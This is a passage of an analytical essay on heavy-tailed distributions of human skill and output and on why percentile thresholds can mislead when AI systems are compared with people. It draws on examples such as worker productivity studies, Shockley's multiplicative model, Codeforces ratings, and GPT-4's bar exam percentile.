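Daniel and Todd also say that the top 1% of workers produce 3.0% of the output in simple jobs and 3.7% in medium ones. Those shares seem to be mistaken, because they are exactly twice what the reported spreads imply. The top 1% can't produce 3% of the output if even the best worker in 10,000 produces only 1.7 times as much as the median. The correct shares are about 1.5% and 1.8%. The survey compares the larger figures with the 4.0% of papers written by the most prolific 1% of scientists with long careers, and argues that light and heavy tails can differ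 very little in practice. After the correction, the scientists' share is more than twice either of the workers' shares. Daniel and Todd warn that they did not check their spreadsheets thoroughly.

The shape of the output distribution for complex jobs is unknown. Hunter and colleagues rejected a bell curve for these jobs because one with that much spread would give nearly 2% of physicians a negative output, which is impossible, not because they saw a heavy tail. With the same spread, a physician at the 99th percentile would do about 2.1 times as much as the median physician under a bell curve and 2.9 times as much under a lognormal. For the simpler jobs, Daniel and Todd point out that Hunter and colleagues seem to have assumed a bell curve without testing its tails.

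### How productive professors think they are

Counting papers gives a minor paper the same weight as a major discovery and ignores how much money and time each researcher had. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, tried to avoid both problems by asking researchers what they would give up for more resources. They reasoned that someone who expects to produce a lot of knowledge with a grant should be willing to give up more salary to get it.

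They used a survey of 4,003 professors at major American research institutions. Each professor considered hypothetical offers from their employer, such as $1 million in extra research funding over five years, or no administrative duties, in return for lower pay. The professors gave the lowest salary at which they would accept. The median professor would give up about 10 cents of salary for each extra dollar of funding. Bertolotti and colleagues then fitted a model in which

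output = *A* × funding^*γ* × research time^(1−*γ*)

where *γ* is how much a researcher's work depends on money and *A* is the researcher's productivity, meaning how much knowledge they expect to get from given amounts of money and time.

After adjustments for field and many personal characteristics, professors at the 90th percentile of productivity were about 30 times as productive as those at the 10th. Among manufacturing firms, the same ratio is usually between 1.5 and 5. Bertolotti and colleagues report that productivity follows a power law among the top 20% and the top 1% of professors, with tail exponents of about 2 to 3. If that is right, a professor at the 99th percentile is between 2.2 and 3.2 times as productive as one at the 90th. Lotka's exponent of 1 implies a much heavier tail, with a ratio of 10.

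These are estimates of what professors believe about themselves, based on hypothetical offers. Only 3.3% of those invited completed the survey, although their publication and grant records were similar to those of non-respondents. Professors with higher estimated productivity also tended to have published more, which suggests that the method measures something real. Bertolotti and colleagues call the spread a plausible upper bound. The evidence for a power law is weaker than the evidence for a wide spread. It comes from fitting lines to plots of log rank against log productivity, and a wide lognormal could also produce a nearly straight line.

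### How heavy the tails are

Daniel and Todd wrote their survey for the effective altruism movement, which wanted to know how much hiring the best people matters. They found heavy tails in many fields, but how heavy they were varied greatly. Among physicists with long careers, the most cited 1% receive about 7% of the citations. Among companies funded by the startup investor Y Combinator, the top 1% account for over 80% of the total value. They therefore recommend reporting the share held by the top 1%, or the ratio of the top to the median, instead of just calling a distribution heavy-tailed.

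One reader who commented on the survey thought it still used "heavy-tailed" too freely. Lognormal distributions count as heavy-tailed, but one with a small spread (*σ*) is almost impossible to distinguish from a bell curve. The top 1% hold only about 1.3% of the total when *σ* is 0.1, and about 9% when *σ* is 1. The reader suspected that the output of cooks and mail carriers is lognormal and that nobody could tell. This seems right, and it means a distribution's spread can be more informative than its name. Other commenters objected that book sales and citations partly measure popularity, so a large gap in either need not be a large gap in skill.

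The table below gives the ratio of the 99th percentile to the median where one is available. Most of the ratios come from Daniel and Todd, and many depend on the fitted curve. The groups also differ in how selective they are. The novelists had already spent at least six weeks on the bestseller list, and the physicists had published for at least 20 years, so neither ratio applies to everyone who writes novels or studies physics.

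| Domain and measure | Best-fitting shape | 99th percentile compared with median | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple jobs such as mail carrier, output | roughly a bell curve | 1.4 times | moderate; many studies, but the tails were not tested |
| Medium jobs such as cook, output | roughly a bell curve | 1.7 times | moderate, for the same reason |
| Complex jobs such as physician, output | unknown | 2.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the shape | weak; only the spread was estimated |
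| NBA players, points per minute | not heavy-tailed | not available | weak; few shapes compared |
| NBA players, career points | power law with a cutoff | not available | good; it beat the other six shapes |
| Physicists with long careers, papers | lognormal | 3.8 times | moderate; 2,887 careers, but no other heavy-tailed shape tested |
| Physicists with long careers, citations | lognormal | 7.5 times | moderate, for the same reason |
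| American professors, believed productivity | heavy-tailed; power law not established | not available; 90th percentile is about 30 times the 10th | weak; hypothetical offers, and an upper bound |
| Bestselling novelists, weeks on the list | heavy-tailed; power law not established | 26 times | good that the tail is heavy, weak on the ratio |
| Startup founders, final value of their shares | heavy-tailed | no ratio, because the median founder gets nothing | good that the tail is heavy, weak on the shape |

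## Whether unequal results mean unequal skill

A bestselling novelist at the 99th percentile spends 26 times as many weeks on the bestseller list as the median one, but few readers would say they write 26 times as well. Weeks on the list are a reward, like income, prizes and citations, while the novels themselves are the output. Skill is what someone can do given the same time, tools and opportunities as everyone else, and it may vary much less than rewards or output. If so, an AI system with the skill of a novelist at the 99th percentile is closer to the very best novelists than we would infer from the bestseller list.

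### Steps that multiply

*The fair reward problem* (Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels, 2019) points out that heart rates, running speeds and exam results seldom differ from the average by more than a factor of two or three. But Shockley found that laboratory output followed a lognormal pattern, with the most productive researchers producing up to a hundred times as much as the least productive. He explained that research takes many steps and that a person's abilities at those steps multiply.

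*William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an ecologist's essay, lists the eight steps he had in mind. A researcher has to think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist with the changes a journal wants. If *p*₁ is the chance of clearing the first step, *p*₂ the second and so on, then

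rate of publishing ∝ *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈

Someone who is 50% better than average at all eight steps publishes 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much as the average researcher. Sornette and colleagues use ten steps, which gives 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 times. The model also explains the lognormal distribution of output, because multiplying many independent factors usually produces a lognormal.

The tail is heavier when the same people are good at every step. Suppose that output is the product of a person's abilities at ten steps, that each ability is lognormal, and that the person at the 99th percentile of each is 1.6 times as good as the median. If the ten abilities are unrelated, hardly anyone is outstanding at all of them, and output at the 99th percentile is only about 4.4 times the median. If the same people lead at every step, it is about 110 times the median. Real cases presumably fall somewhere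 in between, because the abilities are partly related.

One very weak step can cancel most of the advantage from the others. A researcher who is 50% better than average at all ten steps produces about 58 times the average, but one who is that good at nine and only a tenth as good as average at the last produces less than four times the average. An AI system that outperforms scientists at nine steps could be held back in the same way unless a person takes over the tenth. Some readers of the essay made this point about human collaborators, who can cover for each other's weaknesses.

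Multiplication widens the gaps between workers much less on easy tasks, because nobody can clear a step more than 100% of the time. If the average worker clears each of ten steps 95% of the time, they complete 60% of their attempts, and a flawless worker completes only 1.7 times as many. A worker can be 50% better at every step only if the average worker clears each step at most two thirds of the time, and so completes fewer than 2% of attempts. This may partly explain why the output of cooks and mail carriers varies so little, though their output also depends on speed.

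In Shockley's model, large differences in output come from skill, even though no single ability varies much. Pay can be more equal than output. According to the essay, the best researcher in a laboratory might earn 50% to 100% more than the average one while producing ten times as much. In other markets, pay is less equal than output.

### One performer for a whole market

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) how small differences in talent can lead to huge differences in income. His argument works best when buyers prefer one excellent performance to several mediocre ones and the best performer can serve more buyers at little extra cost.

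Textbooks meet both conditions. If one economics textbook is 2% clearer than its rivals and costs the same, most teachers will choose it, and the publisher can print enough copies for all of them. The tenth-best textbook may sell almost nothing. The winning author's income then depends mostly on how many students take economics, and very little on whether the lead was 2% or 4%.

In the lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities*, Autor (2026) asks whether skewed earnings reflect skewed ability "or something else", using broadcast television as a case study. A comedian who can play to a few hundred people a night in a theatre can reach a whole country on television with the same skill.

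The effect is weaker where quality suffers as the audience grows. Rosen noted that a concert is better in a hall of moderate size than in Yankee Stadium. The effect hardly arises for a cook or a mail carrier, who can serve only so many people a day however good they are. The jobs with light tails in the evidence above are also jobs whose output nobody can copy, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from simpler tasks and how much from smaller markets.

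### Success that breeds more success

In Rosen's account, the larger rewards go to the better performers. But rewards can also become very unequal among equally skilled people if each success makes the next one more likely. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says "to everyone who has more will be given".

*A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* models cumulative advantage with an urn of balls. In the simplest version, the urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Drawing red represents a success, such as publishing a paper, and an extra red ball is then added to the urn. Drawing black changes nothing. After *n* successes, the chance that the next draw is also a success is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so it rises from 1/2 at the start to 2/3 after one success and 3/4 after two.

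Suppose that 1,000 people with identical skill each draw until their first black ball. The share with at least *n* successes is 1/(*n* + 1), so about 500 people get at least one, 100 get at least nine, and ten get at least 99. For large *n* this is a power law with a tail exponent of 1, the same as in Lotka's count of scientific papers. So although you would expect a heavy tail in publications if scientists differed a lot in skill, you could also get one if they were all equally skilled.

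Nobody can rerun a career to see how much of its outcome was luck. But in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the same music market several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers split the rest at random among eight "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

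Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently, and even more unequal in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Success also became harder to predict, because the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. The highest-quality songs, as measured by popularity in the independent group, never did very badly, and the lowest-quality songs never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts (2009) got similar results from participants with different demographics and tastes.

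Salganik and colleagues conclude that Rosen's explanation is incomplete, because some of the gap between hits and other songs came from listeners influencing each other. Their market was small and artificial, and they studied songs rather than careers. But they expect social influence to be much stronger in the real world, where marketing and media attention add to it.

Cumulative advantage can also amplify differences in skill. A basketball player who scores slightly more per minute will tend to get more minutes, which would help explain why career points in the NBA are much more unequal than points per minute.

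### The shape of the tail depends on the unit

Results are a poor guide to skill, but even if skill is measured directly, whether it has a heavy tail depends on the units used.

Suppose four researchers publish 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 papers. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, their scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Ranks and percentiles are the same on both scales. But the leader has ten times as many papers as the runner-up and 90% of the total, while the leader's logarithmic score is only 1.5 times the runner-up's and half of the total. The logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows a bell curve, so changing the scale can remove a heavy tail without changing anyone's rank.

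For some quantities, this kind of relabelling would be illegitimate. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the example of length, which can be measured in inches or centimetres. A table twice as long as another is twice as long in either unit. Other scales, called ordinal, record only an order, so any change that keeps the order is legitimate. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, whom Open Measure's *Ordinal Scale (Dictionary Entry)* quotes, gave the hardness of minerals as the classic example and also mentioned scales of intelligence. Stevens's rule was to use only statistics that remain valid after every legitimate change of scale. Percentiles meet that requirement on an ordinal scale, but tail exponents and the share held by the top 1% do not.

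IQ test makers typically give the test to a large sample, rank the raw scores, and give each rank the value it would have on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone at the 84th percentile gets 115, and someone at the 98th gets about 130. This method produces a bell curve however lopsided the raw scores are, so the shape of the IQ distribution is not evidence that intelligence has a light tail. An IQ of 160 also doesn't mean 60% more intelligence than an IQ of 100.

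Elo ratings, which chess players use, have more content than a ranking because they predict results. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the expected ratio of their scores against each other is

10^(*d*/400) to 1

Elo ratings are logarithmic, so equal rating gaps stand for equal ratios of expected scores. A player with a 400-point lead is expected to outscore the opponent by 10 to 1, and a player with an 800-point lead by 100 to 1. If the ratings in a chess club followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 points, their distribution would have no heavier a tail than that of height. But the player at the 99th percentile would be rated about 700 points above the median player, and would outscore that player by about 56 to 1.

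The ratio of 56 and the rating gap describe the same games, and chess itself doesn't settle which to use. One argument for ratings is that gaps ought to add up. If Ann outscores Ben by 10 to 1 and Ben outscores Carl by 10 to 1, Ann should outscore Carl by 100 to 1. Measured by ratio, that gap is ten times as large as each of the two equal gaps that make it up, which seems odd. On the rating scale, it is twice as large.

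The choice of scale can even change who scores higher on average. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) exam‌ines surveys that ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. It shows that a lognormal change of scale can reverse standard findings about which of two groups is happier on average. The same could happen when comparing an AI system with people. Suppose one researcher produces 1 unit of work, another produces 1,000 and an AI system produces 100. The system produces about a fifth of the human average, which is about 500. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, however, the system scores 2, which is above the human average of 1.5.

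Some evidence can help narrow the choice of scale. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), an Oxford working paper on wellbeing, cites earlier evidence that people's answers rise roughly in a straight line with what they are reporting, which would rule out the more extreme changes of scale. Researchers could look for similar evidence about a skill test, such as by checking whether ten extra points always save the same amount of work. But they would then have chosen hours of work as the unit of skill.

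### What the claim needs in order to be true or false

If a test shows only who is better than whom, any scale that keeps this order describes the results equally well. Some of those scales give a bell curve and others a heavy tail, so "skill is heavy-tailed" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the scale. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* quotes the measurement theorist Roberts, who says that one purpose of measurement theory is to determine "what assertions can meaningfully be made".

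A claim that one performer is several times better than another has force when the unit of measurement matters in itself, as with theorems proved, money raised or patients cured. If the unit is arbitrary, anyone who dislikes the answer can pick another. A hospital that cures 1,000 patients has done ten times as much good as one that cures 100 similar patients, and it would be misleading to report this on a logarithmic scale as 3 against 2.

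Even with units like these, the size of the gap between two people can depend on what is counted. If one doctor cures 90% of patients with some disease and another cures 99%, the second has only 1.1 times as many cures but a tenth as many failures. If every uncured patient dies, the first ratio compares lives saved and the second compares lives lost. Counting theorems has a different problem, because it treats a minor lemma and a famous conjecture as equal. Anyone who calls medical or mathematical skill heavy-tailed has to say which count they mean and why that count matters most.

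### Whether an AI would need the luck as well

An AI system that matched the skill of the best people might still fall short of their results, because some of those results may have come from luck or fame. How much this matters depends on what caused the heavy tail.

If results are unequal because differences in skill multiply across the steps of research, the objection fails, because a system that is as good as the best researcher at every step will produce as much in the same time.

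If the biggest hit came from luck, the objection is true but sets an odd standard. Its songwriter would probably not match it on a second try either, just as the same song succeeded in one of the eight worlds and not in another. A fairer comparison is with the songwriter's expected average over many attempts. That average is hard to estimate from one career, while an AI system can repeat a task thousands of times. Comparing the system's average with the luckiest human career would make the system look less skilled than it is.

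In a superstar market, a system that is only slightly worse than the best person can earn far less. An AI-written textbook that is 2% less clear than the leading one might sell almost no copies. But if the leading textbook disappeared, students would switch to the next one and learn nearly as much, so its sales greatly overstate what they would lose.

Fame is the hardest case because it can help produce the result. A well-known scientist may raise more money for a charity than an unknown one with an equally good letter, because donors trust the name. To test whether an AI system writes better appeals than the well-known scientist, the charity should send both letters unsigned. If it wants to know how much it would raise by using the system, it should send the letters as it would in practice, with the scientist's name only on the scientist's letter. The system's letter could raise more money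 in the unsigned test but less when the scientist's letter is signed.

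## What a percentile hides when the tail is heavy

Suppose an AI system scores at the 95th percentile of the people who do some task, measured in an agreed unit such as theorems proved or patients cured. The system could be almost as good as the best of them or hundreds of times worse, depending on the shape of the distribution. For each of the three most common shapes, a short formula gives the score at any percentile.

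### From percentile to score

In all three formulas, *p* is the percentile written as a fraction, so the 95th percentile is 0.95. For a normal distribution,

score = *μ* + *σz*

where *μ* is the average, *σ* is the standard deviation and *z* is how many standard deviations above the average a person at that percentile is. The value of *z* is 0 at the median, 1.64 at the 95th percentile, 2.33 at the 99th, 3.72 at the 99.99th and 4.75 for the best person in a million.

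For a lognormal distribution,

score = *m* × e^(*σz*)

where *m* is the median, e is about 2.718, *z* is the same as before and *σ* is now the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the scores.

For a power law,

score = *k* × (1 − *p*)^(−1/*α*)

where *k* is the lowest score and *α* is the tail exponent. This follows from the definition. The share of people above a score *x* is (*x*/*k*)^−*α*, and setting that share equal to 1 − *p* and solving for *x* gives the formula. Charpentier and Flachaire (2019), in *Pareto models for risk management*, use it to estimate how large an insurer's rare losses will be.

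The table applies each formula to one example. The normal distribution has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, as IQ scores do. The lognormal has a median of 1 and a *σ* of 1, and the power law has a minimum of 1 and an *α* of 2.

| Position | Normal | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 95th percentile | 124.7 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| 99th percentile | 134.9 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
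| 99.99th percentile | 155.8 | 41.2 | 100 |
| One in a million | 171.3 | 116 | 1,000 |
| One in a million, divided by 95th percentile | 1.4 | 22 | 224 |

A system at the 95th percentile outperforms 95% of people in every column. But the one-in-a-million person scores 1.4 times as much as the system in the first column, 22 times as much in the second and 224 times as much in the third.

The first ratio depends on where the IQ scale places its zero, which is arbitrary. Mail carriers' output has a real zero and gives nearly the same ratio. If their output follows a bell curve with the spread reported earlier, the best mail carrier in a million delivers about 1.45 times as much as one at the 95th percentile.

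The lognormal and the power law have almost the same 99th-percentile score, 10.2 and 10.0, but their one-in-a-million scores are 116 and 1,000. Researchers with a human baseline of a few hundred people could hardly tell these two distributions apart.

High percentiles also look more similar than they are. Skycak, in *It's Too Easy To Gas Yourself Up Thinking About Your Percentile*, recommends counting people instead. In a country of 100 million, a million people are at or above the 99th percentile and 10,000 are at or above the 99.99th. Under the power law in the table, each extra nine in the percentile multiplies the score by about 3.2, although the percentile barely changes.

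### The people above the threshold

If the 95th percentile is too far from the top, raising the threshold fixes the problem when skill follows a bell curve but not when it follows a power law.

Take any threshold *u* on a power law. Among the people above it, the share who also exceed some higher score *x* is (*x*/*u*)^−*α*. Adding up these shares over every score above *u* gives those people's average lead over the threshold, so

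average above *u* = *u* + ∫ (*x*/*u*)^−*α* d*x* = *u* + *u*/(*α* − 1) = *u* × *α*/(*α* − 1)

where the integral runs from *u* to infinity. The average lead, *u*/(*α* − 1), is proportional to *u*, so it doubles whenever the threshold doubles. If *α* is 2, the people above any threshold score twice the threshold on average. The formula requires *α* to be greater than 1. At 1 or below, the integral is infinite, and the average in any real group depends heavily on its top few members.

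The next table uses the same three distributions to show how far someone exactly at a threshold is behind the average person above it.

| Threshold | Normal | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 6.3 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 99th percentile | 5.1 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 99.99th percentile | 3.6 | 12.8 | 100 |

On the bell curve, the gap shrinks as the threshold rises, so a system that passes a higher percentile is closer to the people still ahead of it. On the power law, the gap grows from 4.5 to 100. The lognormal is in between, because its gap grows in absolute terms but shrinks from 65% to 31% of the threshold score.

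The average score above a threshold is very sensitive to the exponent, *α*. If *α* is 3, people above the threshold average 1.5 times the threshold score. Software packages estimated exponents of 1.20 and 1.08 for bestselling novelists, which give averages of 6 and 13.5 times the threshold.

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) sets out the general result behind these patterns. For most distributions, as a threshold rises, the amounts by which scores exceed it approach one family of curves, whose shape depends on a number called *ξ* (xi). If *ξ* is positive, the tail is a power law with *α* = 1/*ξ*, and the gap grows as the threshold rises. If *ξ* is zero, the tail is exponential and the gap stays the same. If *ξ* is negative, scores have an upper limit, and the gap shrinks to zero as the threshold approaches that limit.

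### How much the top 5% produce

The same formulas give the share of all output that comes from the people at the top. Under the power law with an *α* of 2, the top 5% start at a score of 4.47 and average twice that, or 8.94. The average over everyone is 2, which is twice the minimum. The top 5% therefore produce 0.05 × 8.94 / 2, or about 22%, of the total. In general, if *q* is the fraction of people at the top,

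share of output = *q*^((*α* − 1)/*α*)

The top 5% would produce 6.5% of the total under the bell curve in the table and 26% under the lognormal. The power law's heavier tail shows only higher in the distribution, where the top 0.01% would produce 1% of the total, compared with 0.33% under the lognormal.

A 22% share for the top 5% is more than four times what they would produce if everyone were equal, but everyone else still produces 78% of the total. The top 5% produce most of the output only if the exponent *α* is close to 1. Their share is 14% if *α* is 3, 61% if it is 1.20 and 80% if it is 1.08.

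In the earlier example, an AI system outperformed all but fifty of 50,000 chemists, but it was unclear how much those fifty, the top 0.1%, contribute. Under the power law with an *α* of 2, they would each do twice as much as the system on average but together account for only 3.2% of the field's output. With an *α* of 1.08, they would account for about 60%. The system's percentile would be 99.9 in both cases, but a company that hired it would be missing little of the field's work in the first case and most of it in the second.

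The calculations above start from a fitted curve, and *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) warns that quantities derived from an assumed law may agree with the data much less well than the law itself does. Charpentier and Flachaire note that real data often follow a power law only in the very high tail, perhaps above the 99.9th percentile. In that case the 95th and 99th percentiles fall below the range where the power law holds, and the exponent alone can't give the share of the top 5%.

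Measuring the share directly is safer where the data allow it. Maleki Almani (2025) calls this share the quantile contribution in *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics*. The usual estimate divides the sum of the values above the chosen percentile by the sum of all values, so it doesn't require assuming a shape for the distribution.

### The argument against percentile thresholds

Some AI developers use a percentile threshold to decide when to call a system superhuman. For example, when OpenAI tested its o1 models for persuasion, it equated "clear superhuman performance" with results above the 95th percentile.

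1. A label such as "expert" or "superhuman" should track what matters about performance.
2. What matters is often output.
3. Output is often heavy-tailed.
4. Percentiles compress the tail.
5. So passing the 95th or 99th percentile does not show that a system is close to the best people.

A label should track what matters, but it also has to rest on something that people can measure reliably. People who assess scientific research have faced this problem for decades, because a few papers receive a very large share of citations. They often count how many of a country's or university's papers are among the most cited 10% or 1% in their field. *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (2018) calls such indicators the most solid available. *An Evaluation of Percentile Measures of Citation Impact* (2020) agrees that they are robust but counts the loss of information as an important disadvantage.

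If citations are averaged instead, a single famous paper can dominate a university's average. Newman shows that a power law with a tail exponent of 2 or less has no finite standard deviation, so averages can differ greatly from one sample to the next. An AI developer who replaced percentiles with average output would have the same problem. A heavier tail makes a percentile less informative about how far apart performers are, but it also makes that distance harder to measure in any other way.

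The claim that output is what matters fits research, sales and fundraising well, but it fits flying an airliner badly, because passengers care much more about whether a pilot ever crashes than about how good the best landings are. Output also depends on more than the person. Bertolotti and colleagues attribute only about half of the variance in scientific output to differences in researchers' productivity. The most productive researchers also tend to have more funding and time, so matching their output might require a similar budget.

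Whether output is heavy-tailed depends on the job, and the evidence for heavy tails is much weaker in ordinary work. If cooks' output follows a bell curve with the spread reported earlier, the best cook in a million produces about 1.65 times as much as one at the 95th percentile, so a system that passed the 95th percentile would be fairly close to the best cook. Even where the tail is heavy, a pure power law may overestimate the gap at the very top, since a power law with a cutoff often fits better.

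The claim that percentiles compress the tail is the easiest to confirm. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how several of the company's models would have done on Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests and rates participants.

| Change of model | Rating | Gain in rating | Percentile | Gain in percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | 808 to 1258 | 450 | 11th to 62nd | 51 |
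| o1-ioi to an early o3 | 2214 to 2724 | 510 | 98th to 99.8th | 1.8 |

The second improvement was larger in rating points, but it raised the percentile by less than a twentieth as much as the first. If Codeforces ratings work like chess ratings, the early o3 would have outscored o1-ioi by about 19 to 1. Someone looking only at the percentiles might have thought progress had nearly stopped.

Percentiles also compress differences at the bottom. *CodeElo* (2025), which also rates AI models on Codeforces problems, puts models rated 21 and 315 at the same 0.0th percentile. Percentiles change quickly where there are many people and slowly where there are few, whether or not the tail is heavy. The compression matters more when the tail is heavy, because more of the output comes from the range where the percentile hardly changes.

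Some researchers have tried to recover the information about the tail that a percentile hides. *Rank analysis of most cited publications, a new approach for research assessments* (2023) notes that breakthroughs may be only 0.01% or 0.02% of papers, far rarer than the top 1% or 10% that assessors usually count. But if a power law links the counts at different percentiles, assessors can use counts of the more common papers to estimate how many very rare ones a country will produce.

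A similar method might work for AI. A system can attempt a task thousands of times, so a developer could count how many of its attempts rank in the top 10%, 1% and 0.1% of human work and see how quickly the counts fall. This would be much more informative than a single percentile. It would still depend on the pattern continuing beyond the data, and that assumption can fail badly. The lognormal and the power law have nearly equal scores at the 99th percentile but diverge widely beyond it.

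A system that passes the 95th percentile could be far below the best people, close to them, or better than all of them, because the threshold only sets a minimum. Finding out how far above it the system is requires the actual score.

A high percentile can also be unimpressive without a heavy tail. *95%-ile isn't that good*, an essay by a programmer, describes 95th-percentile players of the video game Overwatch who constantly make basic mistakes, such as standing next to the target they need to occupy instead of on it. It argues that most people could reach that level by noticing and fixing such mistakes. This is one player's impression, but it suggests that beating 95% of participants may take little skill in activities where few people practise seriously.

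### Where a percentile threshold still works

Percentile thresholds work well for tasks with a ceiling, such as recognising handwritten digits, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes as effectively solved since the early 2000s. A very good reader already gets nearly every digit right, so the best reader can't be hundreds of times as productive. The remaining errors may still matter if a system reads millions of cheques.

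Sometimes the human body sets the ceiling. *How much can a human being lift?* (2026) models the results of Olympic weightlifters and finds a probability above 99.9% that men's lifting ability has an upper limit. For women, the probability is 96% in the snatch and 94% in the clean and jerk. The tail for the men's snatch has a *ξ* of −0.31, so each time the threshold rises by one unit, the average lead of the lifters above it shrinks by about a quarter of a unit. A machine that lifted more than 99% of these athletes would be close to the strongest of them, although machines such as forklifts can lift far more than any human.

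The ceiling has to come from the task or from the limits of human ability, because a ceiling that comes only from the test can be misleading. If 5% of candidates get full marks in an easy mathematics exam, a system that also gets full marks ties with the best of them. But some of those candidates may be able to prove theorems that the others could not follow, and the exam would not show it.

Percentiles are also the right measure when a decision depends on rank. Suppose 20 random members of a profession apply for a job, and the employer will choose an AI system only if it is better than all of them. A system at the 95th percentile has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of beating all 20, and one at the 99th percentile has an 82% chance. These chances are the same whether skill follows a bell curve or a power law, so the employer doesn't need to know how good the best person in the world is.

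*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". For a single job, a system that costs less than any worker and outperforms 95% of them threatens about 95% of the positions, whatever the shape of the tail. But the share of output those 95% produce depends on the tail. It is 78% if *α* is 2 and only 20% if *α* is 1.08. In the second case, a system could replace nearly everyone in a profession without replacing most of the profession's output.

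Finally, some harms require only ordinary competence, repeated many times. Suppose the amounts fraudsters steal follow the power law in the first table. The median fraudster takes 1.4 units, and the most successful in a million takes 1,000. About 700 copies of a system only as good as the median fraudster could steal as much as that one person, if they did not run out of victims. A threshold at the 50th percentile might therefore give a useful warning, while a warning at the 95th could come too late.

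Many ordinary attempts can match one exceptional one only when their results add up. The money from 700 small thefts can equal the money from one large theft, but 700 ordinary mathematicians may never prove a theorem that one exceptional mathematician could.

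## How the choice of comparison group changes the result

A system's percentile also depends on who else is in the group, as the X-ray example showed, and a short formula gives the size of the effect. Let *q* be the share of all people who have some skill, and assume for now that each of them outperforms everyone who lacks it. If a system outperforms a fraction *e* of the skilled people, the only people ahead of it are the other skilled ones, who make up *q*(1 − *e*) of the population. The fraction of all people that the system outperforms is therefore

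1 − *q*(1 − *e*)

If 1% of people have the skill, the weakest of them is at about the 99th percentile of the whole population and the median one is at the 99.5th. A system at the 95th percentile of the population would be worse than everyone who has the skill, while one at the 95th percentile of the people who have it would be at the 99.95th percentile of the population.

Converting in the other direction is much less reliable. If a system outperforms a fraction *P* of everyone, it outperforms

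*e* = 1 − (1 − *P*)/*q*

of the skilled people, and dividing by a small *q* magnifies any error. A system at the 99.5th percentile of the population beats half of the experts if experts are 1% of people, three quarters of them if they are 2%, and none if they are 0.5%. Few professions have an edge sharp enough to settle which of these shares is right. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether retired radiologists and final-year trainees count.

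The formula also assumes that no amateur is better than any expert. That is nearly true of reading X-rays but probably not of persuasion, where some Reddit commenters may well be better than some professional canvassers. If the system outperforms a fraction *n* of the people without the skill, its position among everyone is

*qe* + (1 − *q*)*n*

which reduces to the first formula when *n* is 1. Suppose again that 1% of people are experts, and that a system beats half of them and 95% of everybody else. It is then at about the 95th percentile of the population. With no overlap between the groups, a system at that percentile was worse than every expert, and here it beats half of them.

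### Four percentiles for one bar exam score

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score of 298 out of 400, in the top 10% of test takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, worked out where the same score would fall in other groups of candidates.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
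|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

OpenAI gave no source for GPT-4's percentile. The researchers who ran the simulated exam had mentioned a chart "from a recent exam administration" in a footnote to an early draft, and Martínez found that the figure fits a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median February candidate scored about 264, compared with 282 in July, so GPT-4 was compared with a much weaker group than the July candidates.

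Among July candidates, GPT-4 drops to the 68th percentile. About 23% of July candidates nationally are retaking the exam, and excluding them lowers GPT-4 to the 62nd.

The last row includes only people who passed, because those who failed do not become lawyers. The conversion formula is exact here because everyone who passed outscored everyone who failed. Martínez estimates that 69% of first-time takers reach the usual pass mark of 270 and 38% score higher than GPT-4, so GPT-4 beats 1 − 0.38/0.69, or 45%, of those who passed. Martínez's abstract instead gives the 48th percentile, which corresponds to a score of 300 in the paper's conversion table.

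The two lowest figures are rough because the exam's national organisers do not publish percentiles, so Martínez fitted a bell curve to the average score and the pass rate. This method is likely to be off by a few percentile points, but that would not explain a gap of 45. The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. But every row of the table uses the same score of 298, so the choice among them depends on who should count as a test taker, which regrading would not settle.

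The essay column is less reliable because the essay score is doubtful. The lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays had no official marking guide and no reported training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. The multiple-choice score is more reliable. When Martínez repeated that half of the test, GPT-4 got 75.6% of answers right, almost the same as the original 75.7%.

### Crowd workers and selected solvers

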